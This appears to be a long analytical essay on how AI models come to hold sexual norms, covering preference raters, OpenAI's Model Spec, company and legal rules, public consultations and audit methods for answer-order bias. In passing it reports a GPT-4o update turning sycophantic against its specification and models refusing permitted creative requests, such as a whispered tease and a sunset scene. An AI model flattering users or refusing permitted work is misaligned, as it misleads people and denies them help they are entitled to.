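In real training, the reward model also responds to tone and length, and developers may stop long before they reach the best solution. But the tendency to favour the majority is well known. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* that most of these training methods assume one set of rewards can represent everybody, so they average over people who disagree. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same formula.

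### Choosing from a short menu

The raters in the novelist's case could choose between a reply containing the scene and a refusal, but raters often have to choose between replies that are much more alike.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants saw everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and picked the reply they liked best. The researchers had selected some replies to express contrasting values, such as traditional and secular ones. Preferences differed widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered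 only 41 per cent of the human preferences.

Raters can teach a model only through the replies they compare, usually no more than four, all written by models. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four replies in the usual way, only 15 per cent contained at least one traditional reply. Asking one model to write four replies with diverse values raised the figure to 60 per cent.

When a woman tells a model that her boyfriend wants her to move in with him, the four replies shown to a rater might all congratulate her and differ only in their advice about the lease. A rater who thinks she should marry first then has no way to express that view. A company could therefore hire only devout raters and still end up with a model that treats cohabitation as unremarkable.

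Recruiting a wider range of people doesn't solve this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people, including representative samples from Britain and the United States, and deliberately covered subjects on which cultures disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods still struggled to learn a preference for traditional values from it, because the replies people rated were too similar. They built another dataset, Community Alignment, from their own more varied replies, with 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries.

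The requests in the 15,000-person study were not chosen to test sexual morality, so the missing replies could be more or less common for requests on that topic. Some models also gave more traditional replies in Hindi than in English.

### Who does the rating?

OpenAI described its raters unusually clearly in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company had hired about 40 contractors, 19 of whom answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups among the respondents, at 22 per cent each, followed by Americans at 17 per cent. Nineteen people are too few to say much about later models. Still, if raters simply passed on the sexual norms of their home countries, such a pool would be unlikely to produce the liberal answers that OpenAI's models tend to give.

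*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that data-labelling work in general relies disproportionately on people in poorer countries. But the labels don't necessarily match opinion there. *NLPositionality* (2023) had 1,096 people from 87 countries label examples of hate speech and of socially acceptable behaviour, and compared their answers with existing datasets and models. According to Davani and colleagues' summary, the datasets and models most closely matched the answers of people who were Western, white, college-educated and young. Both findings can be true, because people can label text according to a client's expectations instead of their own.

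*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) used labels from raters trained in safety policy. Although the researchers worked at Google, they had no demographic information about these raters, so they could not tell whether the raters differed from the public because of their training or their backgrounds.

Research datasets are more open, but they are designed to reveal disagreement, so their raters may not resemble the people companies hire. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations from 173 people in the United States and India, and a second set from 123 Americans. After the researchers removed careless raters, every conversation in the second set had 104 ratings, whereas most datasets have three to five. Three raters can easily agree on a conversation that divides the population 60 to 40. Race was the most common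 topic in the second set, at 22 per cent of conversations, while gender accounted for 10 per cent, so DICES is more informative about disagreement over safety in general than about sexual norms.

### How much do raters disagree about sex?

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found English social media comments. The participants also completed the MFQ-2, the questionnaire that includes the purity scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings were lowest in Oceania and in the group containing China and its neighbours (both 0.80) and highest in Arab countries (1.19).

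A rater's country was a poor predictor of their ratings. It accounted for 2.9 per cent of the variation, compared with 0.7 per cent for region and 39.5 per cent for differences between individuals. People who scored one point above their country's average on purity rated comments only 0.05 points more offensive, compared with 0.14 points for care. So a company that recruited raters with a strong concern for purity would get slightly stricter labels, at least for comments like these, most of which were not chosen for their sexual content.

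Raters in different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups, including gay and transgender people. In one of the most divisive comments, the writer asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American groups called it offensive, while most in the other four did not. People could object to the comment because it condemns gay couples or because it mentions the decline of a law they hold sacred. Arab and North American raters might therefore have chosen the same label despite holding opposite sexual norms, and a model trained on that label would learn only that the comment was offensive.

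#### Sexual content compared with violence

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) provide more direct figures in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, though they surveyed social media users, not AI raters. They asked 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 types of harmful posts. Participants said how much they would fine the person who posted each type, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it at once. The researchers used these amounts to rank the types by severity. The table shows the median rank for sexual content and for violence, where 1 is the most severe.

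| Country | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 21.5 | 43 |
| India | 30.5 | 43 |
| Philippines | 32 | 46 |
| United States | 32 | 23 |
| Indonesia | 37.5 | 42 |
| Turkey | 37.5 | 41 |
| Brazil | 39.5 | 27 |
| Vietnam | 43.5 | 40 |

Americans considered violent posts more severe than sexual ones, while Egyptians considered sexual posts far more severe. Judging by these figures, Egyptian raters would probably teach a model to be stricter about sex than about violence, and American raters would not.

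The rankings are relative, so a country can rank sexual content low because its people are even more worried about something else. Indonesians are much more likely than Americans to condemn pornography, but they gave sexual posts a lower rank. Countries also disagreed more about particular posts than the medians show. The strictest and most lenient countries were 43 places apart on both adult sexual activity and sexually explicit language. Each type received only about 100 ratings per country, so small differences in rank mean little.

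#### Men and women

Rastogi and colleagues studied differences between raters using 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an AI-generated image, of which 300 were sexually explicit, 250 violent and 450 biased against a group. They recruited 637 raters, balanced by sex, age and ethnicity. A randomly chosen rating from a woman had a 0.55 probability of being more severe than one from a man, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

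To see whether this could affect a safety decision, the researchers simulated panels of five raters. In each category, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 images that panels of men were likely to pass. Even 14 would be less than 5 per cent of the explicit images. Hiring only women or only men as raters would therefore change some of a company's decisions about sexual images, but not the great majority. Age did not greatly affect judgements of explicit or violent images.

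### Raters' opinions and their instructions

Raters usually work from guidelines. A woman who enjoys erotic novels may still mark an erotic reply as unacceptable because she is following them, so her rating is weak evidence of her own sexual norms.

Davani and colleagues gave half their participants a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and hurtful insults. The others used their own judgement. Regional differences in ratings were somewhat smaller among people with the definition but remained significant, so opinions can influence ratings even when everyone has the same instruction. Professional raters may receive much more detailed rules and training, which could leave less room for personal views.

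Written rules can also contain a sexual norm. *BingoGuard* (2025), which describes tools for moderating text, sorts sexual content into four levels of risk. Educational material about sexual wellness is in the lowest level. Even a request for help compiling a blocklist of sexual content is in the second. Descriptions of sexual fantasies are in the third, and the highest contains both hard-core descriptions of sex and graphic accounts of sexual enslavement.

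These levels largely follow how explicit the text is. Someone concerned only with harm to a victim would place a graphic scene between a happily married couple far below an account of enslavement. Someone concerned with degradation, or a company that wanted to keep explicit text off its product, might place them closer together. A rater who follows the scheme has to give both the same label, regardless of her own view.

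In the image study, the policy-trained raters agreed with the public more on explicit images than on biased ones. The policy-trained raters and two automated classifiers all judged 51 of the 300 explicit images unsafe, compared with 21 of the 250 violent ones. This may be because rules about nudity are easier to write. The study deliberately used images that had divided earlier raters, so these figures don't measure how strict the rules are with ordinary images.

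Human labels can also affect the text used in pretraining, because developers use them to train filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Google used its Perspective filter in training Gemini. Davani and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for comments with their participants' ratings and found the closest match in Latin America and the Arab countries, and the weakest in Oceania and the group containing China. This suggests that an American company's filter may not simply reproduce American norms. Most of the comments were not about sex, however, so the pattern may not hold for erotica.

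### Would different raters produce a different model?

There is very little causal evidence on this, and almost none on sexual norms. In one of the few direct experiments, Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, then trained copies of seven open models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on different groups' ratings. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

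Men rated the same replies as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings then produced text that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than text from models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The choice of raters therefore affects behaviour, but the effect was modest, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with no training.

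How disagreement was handled had a larger effect than the raters' sex. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, replacing each reply's ratings with the majority verdict reduced it by 16, and using only unanimous ratings reduced it by 4. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data, because keeping every rating also leaves more examples to train on, and raters were unanimous on only about 15 per cent of the replies.

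Preference training may also have less influence on a model's stated values than the love-scene example suggests. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' values through the stages after pretraining and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, had the most influence. Further training on widely used preference datasets changed the values very little. But preference training could override the values learned from the examples when the researchers used artificial datasets in which the competing replies expressed sharply different values.

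These findings fit the evidence that raters usually choose between similar replies, and they suggest that raters could influence a model's conduct more than its opinions. Writing a sex scene and refusing to write one are very different replies, so even a small majority of raters preferring one could change how often the model refuses. But two replies to a question about premarital sex may both call it a personal choice, and then the ratings can hardly change the model's view. This is a plausible explanation for why a model might tolerate pornography but refuse to write it, though nobody has shown that it is correct.

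Comparisons of models with and without later training add little evidence about the raters' influence. The instruction-tuned models that did better in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* also differed from the others in size and training text. The study that traced purity inside models compared base models with their tuned versions, but it couldn't separate the raters' influence from the rest of the training.

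Researchers could test raters' influence directly by collecting ratings of the same love scenes and relationship advice from Swedes and from Indonesians, then training a separate copy of one model on each set. They could then ask both copies about premarital sex and see which requests each refuses. They would also need a third copy, trained on ratings from Indonesians who had to follow an American company's guidelines, to find out how much the raters' own morality still affects the model under those instructions.

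## Who writes the rules on sexual content, and whose views count?

Raters who follow guidelines apply norms that someone else wrote. OpenAI's main public document of this kind is the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI first published it in May 2024 and has revised it several times, so readers can trace a single rule about sex across versions.

### The "erotica or gore" clause

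In the May 2024 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to produce "not safe for work" content by default. It defined this as content that would be inappropriate in a professional conversation, such as erotica, extreme gore, slurs or unprompted swearing. The rule therefore treated a love scene mainly as a breach of etiquette. OpenAI also said it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content in age-appropriate settings.

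The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule headed "Don't respond with erotica or gore". It covered erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, and extreme gore, with exceptions for science, history, news, creative work and other contexts where sensitive material is appropriate. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, calls the earlier position a ban on all sexual content and quotes OpenAI's reason for relaxing it, to "maximize freedom for our users". The new edition also included a comment on future plans, which a user copied into *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, a thread on the company's forum. According to the comment, many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode", and OpenAI was looking for a way to allow both erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts while still drawing "a hard line" against sexual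 deepfakes and revenge porn.

The same clause restricted sex and gore, with the same exceptions, but it was stricter about sex. It restricted only "extreme" gore, so a model could describe an ordinary shooting in any thriller, but it restricted erotica without any such qualifier. Erotica is arguably already the extreme end of writing about sex, since the term doesn't cover a kiss or sex that happens off the page. Even so, the clause put an explicit scene between a married couple in the same category as a dismemberment, although the couple harm nobody. The rule on deepfakes and revenge porn is different because those wrong a real person who has not consented.

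Zvi lists the limits on erotica and gore among OpenAI's February platform rules, which took priority over any developer or user request. By 27 October 2025, OpenAI had two levels of rules that users could not override. "Root" rules apply everywhere, while the company can vary "system" rules with the product or the user's age. An adult mode needs something like this, because the same model has to refuse to write a sexual scene for a minor but write it for an adult.

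The newest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous edition and found the two similar in philosophy and practice, with the highest-level commitments unchanged.

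Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default on following "relevant social norms", as part of a value called care. If a woman in Jakarta asks about moving in with her boyfriend, the relevant norms could be those of her parents, her friends or the city's courts, and these may well conflict.

#### From the rule to the model

A written rule is only partial evidence of what a model does. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new edition of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons: the company usually writes the document up to three months ahead of what its models can do, training can accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and no training covers every situation.

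*SpecEval* (2025) describes the first systematic audit of models against their developers' published rules. One model writes test prompts for each rule, and another answers them. The paper mentions an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification.

Models can also be stricter than their rules. When OpenAI announced the February 2025 edition, it said the section on limits was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. In Lai's tests a few months later, GPT-4o refused to write a whispered tease. The published rules gave no basis for that refusal, unless a tease counts as erotica.

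#### Who drafts it

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from across the company approves the final text. Dozens of employees have contributed wording. Commenters include researchers, engineers, and staff from legal, communications and global affairs, so people concerned with legal risk and press coverage also review rules on erotica.

OpenAI says it does not want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it, and would break the rules if it first asked the user to justify the business ethically. Tobacco kills a large share of its regular users, and no one has shown comparable harm from erotic fiction. A company that declines to judge the tobacco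 business but restricts erotic fiction has either made a moral judgement about sex or has other reasons for caution.

### The adult mode that did not arrive

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for adults who had verified their age. Fortune reports that OpenAI was then under scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health, and that rivals such as Elon Musk's xAI already offered sexually explicit "companions". When people objected to the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

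People objected for different reasons. 404 Media quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, who thought that people were confusing erotica with romantic relationships between users and chatbots. The relationships worried her more, because they could leave users very vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, objected to the erotica itself and said that nobody, including adults, should have erotic role-play with a chatbot. Its *OpenAI to add “Erotica”* asks readers to sign a petition against the plan. The group was called Morality in Media until 2015 but now campaigns in the language of harm and exploitation. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a group's reasons have changed along with its vocabulary.

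OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) says the plan met several difficulties and had always depended on a way to check users' ages and keep minors out. In September 2026 the adult mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotica.

Checking age is hard at this scale. Suppose a service has a billion users, a tenth of them minors, and its age check mistakes one minor in twenty for an adult. Five million minors would then have access to the adult mode. The same check could be good enough for giving teenagers a stricter version, since wrongly restricting an adult does much less harm. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes such a version for 13- to 17-year-olds, launched in August 2026, which has tighter limits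 on violence and explicit sexual content and may not suggest that it has feelings for the user. OpenAI has not yet loosened the rules for adults.

### What other companies allow

Other developers have drawn the line in very different places. The rules below are those that applied in 2025.

- Anthropic's usage policy banned sexually explicit content for everyone, including depictions of sex acts and erotic chats.
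- Google banned content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.
- Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models had no general ban on erotic writing. They prohibited sexual solicitation and supplying obscene material to minors.
- xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of a person's likeness and any sexualisation of children.
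- DeepSeek has to follow China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, which forbid obscene and pornographic content. The same list includes violence.

A novelist who asked for an explicit scene between two consenting adults was breaking Anthropic's rules but not xAI's. Both companies are in California, so national culture can't explain the difference. It could come from their customers, since Anthropic sells largely to businesses, or from what their founders care about.

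These rules only partly explain the behaviour Lai observed. A ban on explicit content doesn't explain why Claude refused the sunset scene, and DeepSeek wrote sensual scenes despite the law. The form of the rules matters too. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character and virtue. A model trained mainly on character must judge for itself what a decent writing assistant does with a sex scene, and its training text may influence that judgement more than it would influence how the model applies a rule.

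### Law, app stores and payment firms

Some company rules on sexual content that look like moral choices come from the law. In the United States, the Constitution does not protect obscene material. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A jury in a conservative county can therefore reach a different verdict on the same work from a jury in San Francisco.

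American law has no equivalent of obscenity for violent material. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that obscenity covers only sexual material. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to worry about sex scenes that doesn't apply to beheadings. This could partly explain why models are stricter about sex than about violence, even if nobody at the company finds sex degrading.

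Age-verification laws add to the pressure. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. A general chatbot would probably fall below that share, but other states can set different thresholds. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to keep children away from pornography but exempts text-only material, so it restricts chatbots that write erotica less than those that generate pornographic images.

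Private gatekeepers have at least as much influence. Apple's App Store guidelines exclude "overtly sexual or pornographic material", a category that includes explicit descriptions as well as pictures. A company that offers its chatbot as an iPhone app has to take that rule seriously in every country where it operates. Payment firms can also cut off a company's income. In July 2025 the game shop Steam removed many adult titles under pressure from payment companies, after an Australian group campaigned against games about rape and incest. Another shop, Itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, so the campaign affected romances as well as the games it targeted.

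When a product needs approval from several gatekeepers, the strictest one sets the limit. If a court would accept explicitness up to level 7 on some scale, an app store up to 4 and a card network up to 5, a company with a single policy for all of them can go no higher than 4. Averaging the views of its users or staff would give a different result. The company's rules may be stricter than most people in any of its markets want, which is one reason to be careful about treating a model's refusals as evidence of a country's norms.

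### A norm inside a safety test

Developers also tune models to do well on safety benchmarks, and a benchmark's definition of harm can contain a sexual norm. REVEAL, a 2025 benchmark for models that read images as well as text, tests for sexual harm, violence and misinformation. Its policy on sexual harm bars sexual language "with or without consent".

Those four words remove the distinction that a harm-based sexual ethic depends on. Under such a policy, a flirtatious message from a wife to her husband and an obscene one to a stranger are both violations, and a model that handles them differently would look less safe than one that refuses both. The people who wrote the policy may just have wanted a rule that an automated judge could apply consistently, since consent is hard to establish from a short conversation. But a developer who trains a model to score well under this policy would teach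 it that sexual language is bad in itself, which is closer to a purity norm than a harm norm. The developer might never notice, because the change would be reported as a lower rate of harmful replies.

### What happened when OpenAI asked the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to find out whether people agree with the Model Spec. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and born in more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries such as Mexico, Kenya, India and Japan. All had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

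Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable, with four possible replies to each. GPT-4o wrote one reply, and a model wrote the other three to represent different opinions about the best answer. Participants ranked the replies, explained their rankings and rated criteria for a good answer. One sample prompt, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was a request for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini, with explicit language allowed.

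OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model behind the 80 per cent figure had itself learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Where the rules are vague, it may have relied on what people usually like, which would make them more likely to agree with it. The figure is also an average over many subjects, so it can hide disagreement on some of them. A company could score 80 per cent while disagreeing with most participants on every question about sex, if those questions made up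 a fifth of the total.

#### The proposal on erotica

OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a reasoning model searched for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new rules and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI then reviewed the drafts internally. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority.

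OpenAI did not adopt the main proposal on sex, which was to allow erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a large share of participants supported the proposal. OpenAI replied that it matched the company's earlier intentions, but that allowing erotica responsibly needed more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account and adds that the provider still has the final say. It also reports that OpenAI turned down a popular proposal to allow more tailored political content, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

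OpenAI had a fair argument for waiting. Participants judged each reply in isolation, and the company notes that they were not asked to weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional dependence. Someone who ranks the Santorini novella first might change her mind if she learned that many teenagers could get it too. The company also never showed participants its final proposals. But it could have asked them about these risks and did not, and it announced an adult mode seven weeks later.

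The sample probably made the public look more permissive than it is. People who read English well in India or Kenya tend to be more educated than their neighbours, and therefore less strict. People from Indonesia, Egypt and Iran took part, though apparently in small numbers. The same study in Indonesian, Arabic and Hausa might have found that participants wanted stricter rules on sexual content than OpenAI's, rather than looser ones.

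#### What a summary leaves out

In January 2026 OpenAI released the participants' criteria as a dataset, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. OpenAI based some of the prompts on the erotica-or-gore rule. Participants rated each criterion from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own.

The full version keeps contradictory criteria, while the core version usually keeps four per prompt, chosen because they were highly rated and compatible with each other. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. In the full version, some participants wanted a reply without moral or religious comment, some wanted it to point out patriarchal power, and one criterion required Islamic context to explain why people accept the practice. The core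 criteria are a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. They omit the Islamic context, which many Senegalese would probably consider central.

Hitzig and colleagues say openly that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. The full version weights people in another way. When a reply meets a criterion, it earns:

contribution = average rating × ⁴√(number of people who rated it)

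The total is then divided by the highest score a reply could achieve. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rate at 6 contributes 12. A criterion that only its author rated, at 10, contributes 10, so one person with a strong preference counts almost as much as 16 people with a moderate one.

To test the scores, the team asked 982 people to rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, 75 per cent of the time for the full version and 76 per cent for the core. Dropping minority views therefore did not worsen the core version's result, but this test could hardly have shown a loss because its benchmark was the crowd's own ranking. For example, a Senegalese Muslim who objected to the lack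 of Islamic context would have made almost no difference to that ranking.

In 2023, for *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. These participants could write the rules themselves, whereas OpenAI's could only react to replies. The team turned the statements with the broadest support into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's version. But all the participants were American, and selecting statements with broad support tends to leave out sex, because broad support is hardest to find on that subject.

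### Whose views should count?

These exercises measure preferences but don't settle whose preferences should count. The obvious candidates are the majority of a model's users, the user's own society, international human rights standards, and the individual user within limits. Two good test cases are a man asking whether it is wrong for him to love another man, and a woman asking whether her husband was entitled to hit her, because countries disagree enormously about homosexuality and much less about wife-beating.

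| Standard | Is it wrong for him to love a man? | Was her husband entitled to hit her? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | Depends on where the users live | No |
| The user's own society | Yes in Nigeria, no in Sweden | Usually no, but yes for some reasons in some countries |
| Human rights standards | Nobody may punish him for it; no view on whether it is a sin | No |
| The user, within limits | He decides | No, whatever he believes |

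#### The majority of users

If a model followed the majority of its users, its answer on wife-beating would be firm, but its answer on homosexuality would depend on where those users lived. If a company had 40 per cent of its users in the United States, 30 per cent in Indonesia and 30 per cent in Brazil, and they shared the views of their compatriots in Pew's survey, about 52 per cent of them would condemn homosexuality. If the company then grew in Brazil until the shares were 40, 20 and 40, the figure would fall to 45 per cent, and the model would have to change its advice to gay men everywhere.

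Democracies don't normally let a majority decide whom a minority may love. A chatbot's users are not even a political community, since they have never agreed to be bound by each other's votes.

#### The user's own society

A serious reason to follow local opinion is that it avoids imposing Californian views on Nigerians. The companies are foreign, unelected and rich, and a Nigerian parent may reasonably ask what right they have to advise her son. American obscenity law already defers somewhat to local opinion through its community standards.

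A model that followed local opinion would tell a gay man in Lagos that he is wrong because 96 per cent of his compatriots think so. He is Nigerian too, and he already knows what most of his compatriots think. Deferring to local opinion would also affect what models say about violence. When surveys list particular reasons for a husband to hit his wife, majorities of women in Mali and Afghanistan have accepted at least one. Someone who wants models to defer to local majorities about sex has to explain why models should not defer to these majorities too. The usual explanation is that the wife is a victim, but that makes harm the deciding test and leaves local opinion to settle only the cases where nobody is hurt.

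Local opinion also changes. Disapproval of divorce in Kenya halved in twelve years, so a model that reflected the older surveys would have produced moral advice based on a view that most Kenyans no longer held.

The man in Lagos needs to know how his family, his employer and the police might react, and a vague answer could put him in danger. To warn him, a model needs an accurate estimate of attitudes in Nigeria, but it doesn't need to express the same condemnation in its own answers.

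OpenAI's October 2025 rules limit deference to local opinion but leave room for local law. Localisation may override only the weakest class of rules, the "guidelines", unless the law requires more. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes in ChatGPT for legal reasons. A government that turns majority opinion into law, as Indonesia has done with premarital sex, therefore has more influence over a model than majority opinion alone.

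#### Human rights standards

Human rights law is clearest on wife-beating. Under the United Nations' 1993 declaration on violence against women, governments should not use custom, tradition or religion as an excuse for failing to act. On homosexuality, the UN Human Rights Committee found in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994) that a law against sex between men violated the right to privacy. Many governments reject that interpretation, and some regard it as a Western invention, though people outside the West also want sexual privacy from the police.

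This standard suits OpenAI, which calls human rights paramount to its mission, but it is incomplete because rights mostly concern what people may do to each other. They protect the gay man from being imprisoned, and they also protect his bishop's freedom to call him a sinner. They don't settle what a model should say if the man asks whether the bishop is right. They also don't settle whether a model should write erotica, since there is no human right to have a chatbot write it.

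#### The user, within limits

The last option is for the model to help users live by their own convictions unless that would hurt someone else. It would help a gay man who wants to come out, and also a devout man who feels the same attraction but wants to remain celibate, without lecturing either of them. It would not help a husband who believes he is allowed to hit his wife act on that belief, because she would be hurt. This is close to the approach OpenAI describes, in which users can change many defaults but not the hard rules.

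A rule that puts the individual's choice first is not neutral between cultures. The countries that value personal autonomy most are also the most permissive about sex, so many people in Jakarta will see the rule as reflecting Swedish values. If a daughter asks a model about her marriage, they might say that the decision concerns her whole family, and that treating it as her private decision favors one culture's view. There is no good way to avoid this, because a standard that lets her parents decide also favors one view, and it puts their wishes above those of the person who asked.

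A second difficulty is that most users never state their convictions, so they get the default, and OpenAI itself says that defaults are powerful. Asking a question first would help in the Jakarta case, but people won't put up with being questioned before every answer.

The limits also need their own justification, or a company can restrict whatever it likes and call it a limit. If the justification is harm, it easily supports bans on deepfakes, revenge porn and sexual content about children. A ban on erotic fiction for adults would need evidence that minors get hold of it or that users become dependent on the chatbot, and research could test both claims. If a company would keep the ban whatever the research found, it would need a different defence, most likely purity.

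## How can an audit tell real skew from a test artefact?

Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether it approves of sex before marriage, and "no" again when asked whether it opposes sex before marriage. Its first answer may reflect a tendency to say "no" more than a conservative sexual norm. Models contradict themselves like this often enough that a single question is poor evidence of a norm. An audit, meaning a planned test of a system by outsiders, needs to separate such tendencies from a real skew.

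### Answers that change with the form of the question

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured this habit in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 1.35 million requests about twenty moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying. A yes/no answer combines a word, a position in the printed list of options, and a verdict. To separate the first two, Huang asked about both approving and opposing the same action, and printed "yes" first in half the cases and "no" first in the other half. If d₁ is the model's pull towards "yes" when "yes" comes first, and d₂ is the pull when "no" comes first, then:

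pull of the word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

pull of the position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off, d₁ was −0.91, on a scale where −1 would mean always choosing "no". A bias towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a bias towards whichever option came last accounted for the other −0.21.

Swapping the question and the order doesn't remove every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no pull towards "yes" or "no", but when Huang replaced those words with neutral labels such as A and B, the model still had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Letting models state their decisions in free text and having a second model record them worked better. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies that both scored, and the results fitted well with ratings the models gave on numeric scales.

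Effects like these can be larger than the differences between countries. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the order of the options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or with the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data was 0.114, and these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Reversing the order of the options could therefore change which country a model seems to resemble.

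Forced choices can also make a model appear to have an opinion it doesn't hold. Khan and colleagues repeated an earlier test in which GPT-4o had seemed to value human lives differently by nationality. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, the model again favoured some countries. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison. Similarly, a model that has to call pornography either acceptable or unacceptable might seem to hold a moral view, even if it would have chosen "not a moral issue" when given that option. But a neutral option also makes it easy for the model to avoid the question, so an auditor should test with and without one and report both results.

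Reversing the order of answer options can change many of a model's individual answers but barely move its average score, because the changes can go in opposite directions and cancel out. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers to a sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 per cent on a racism one. In *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, models' average scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93 and differed by only 0.03. An auditor studying a single topic, such as premarital sex, can't rely on the changes cancelling out.

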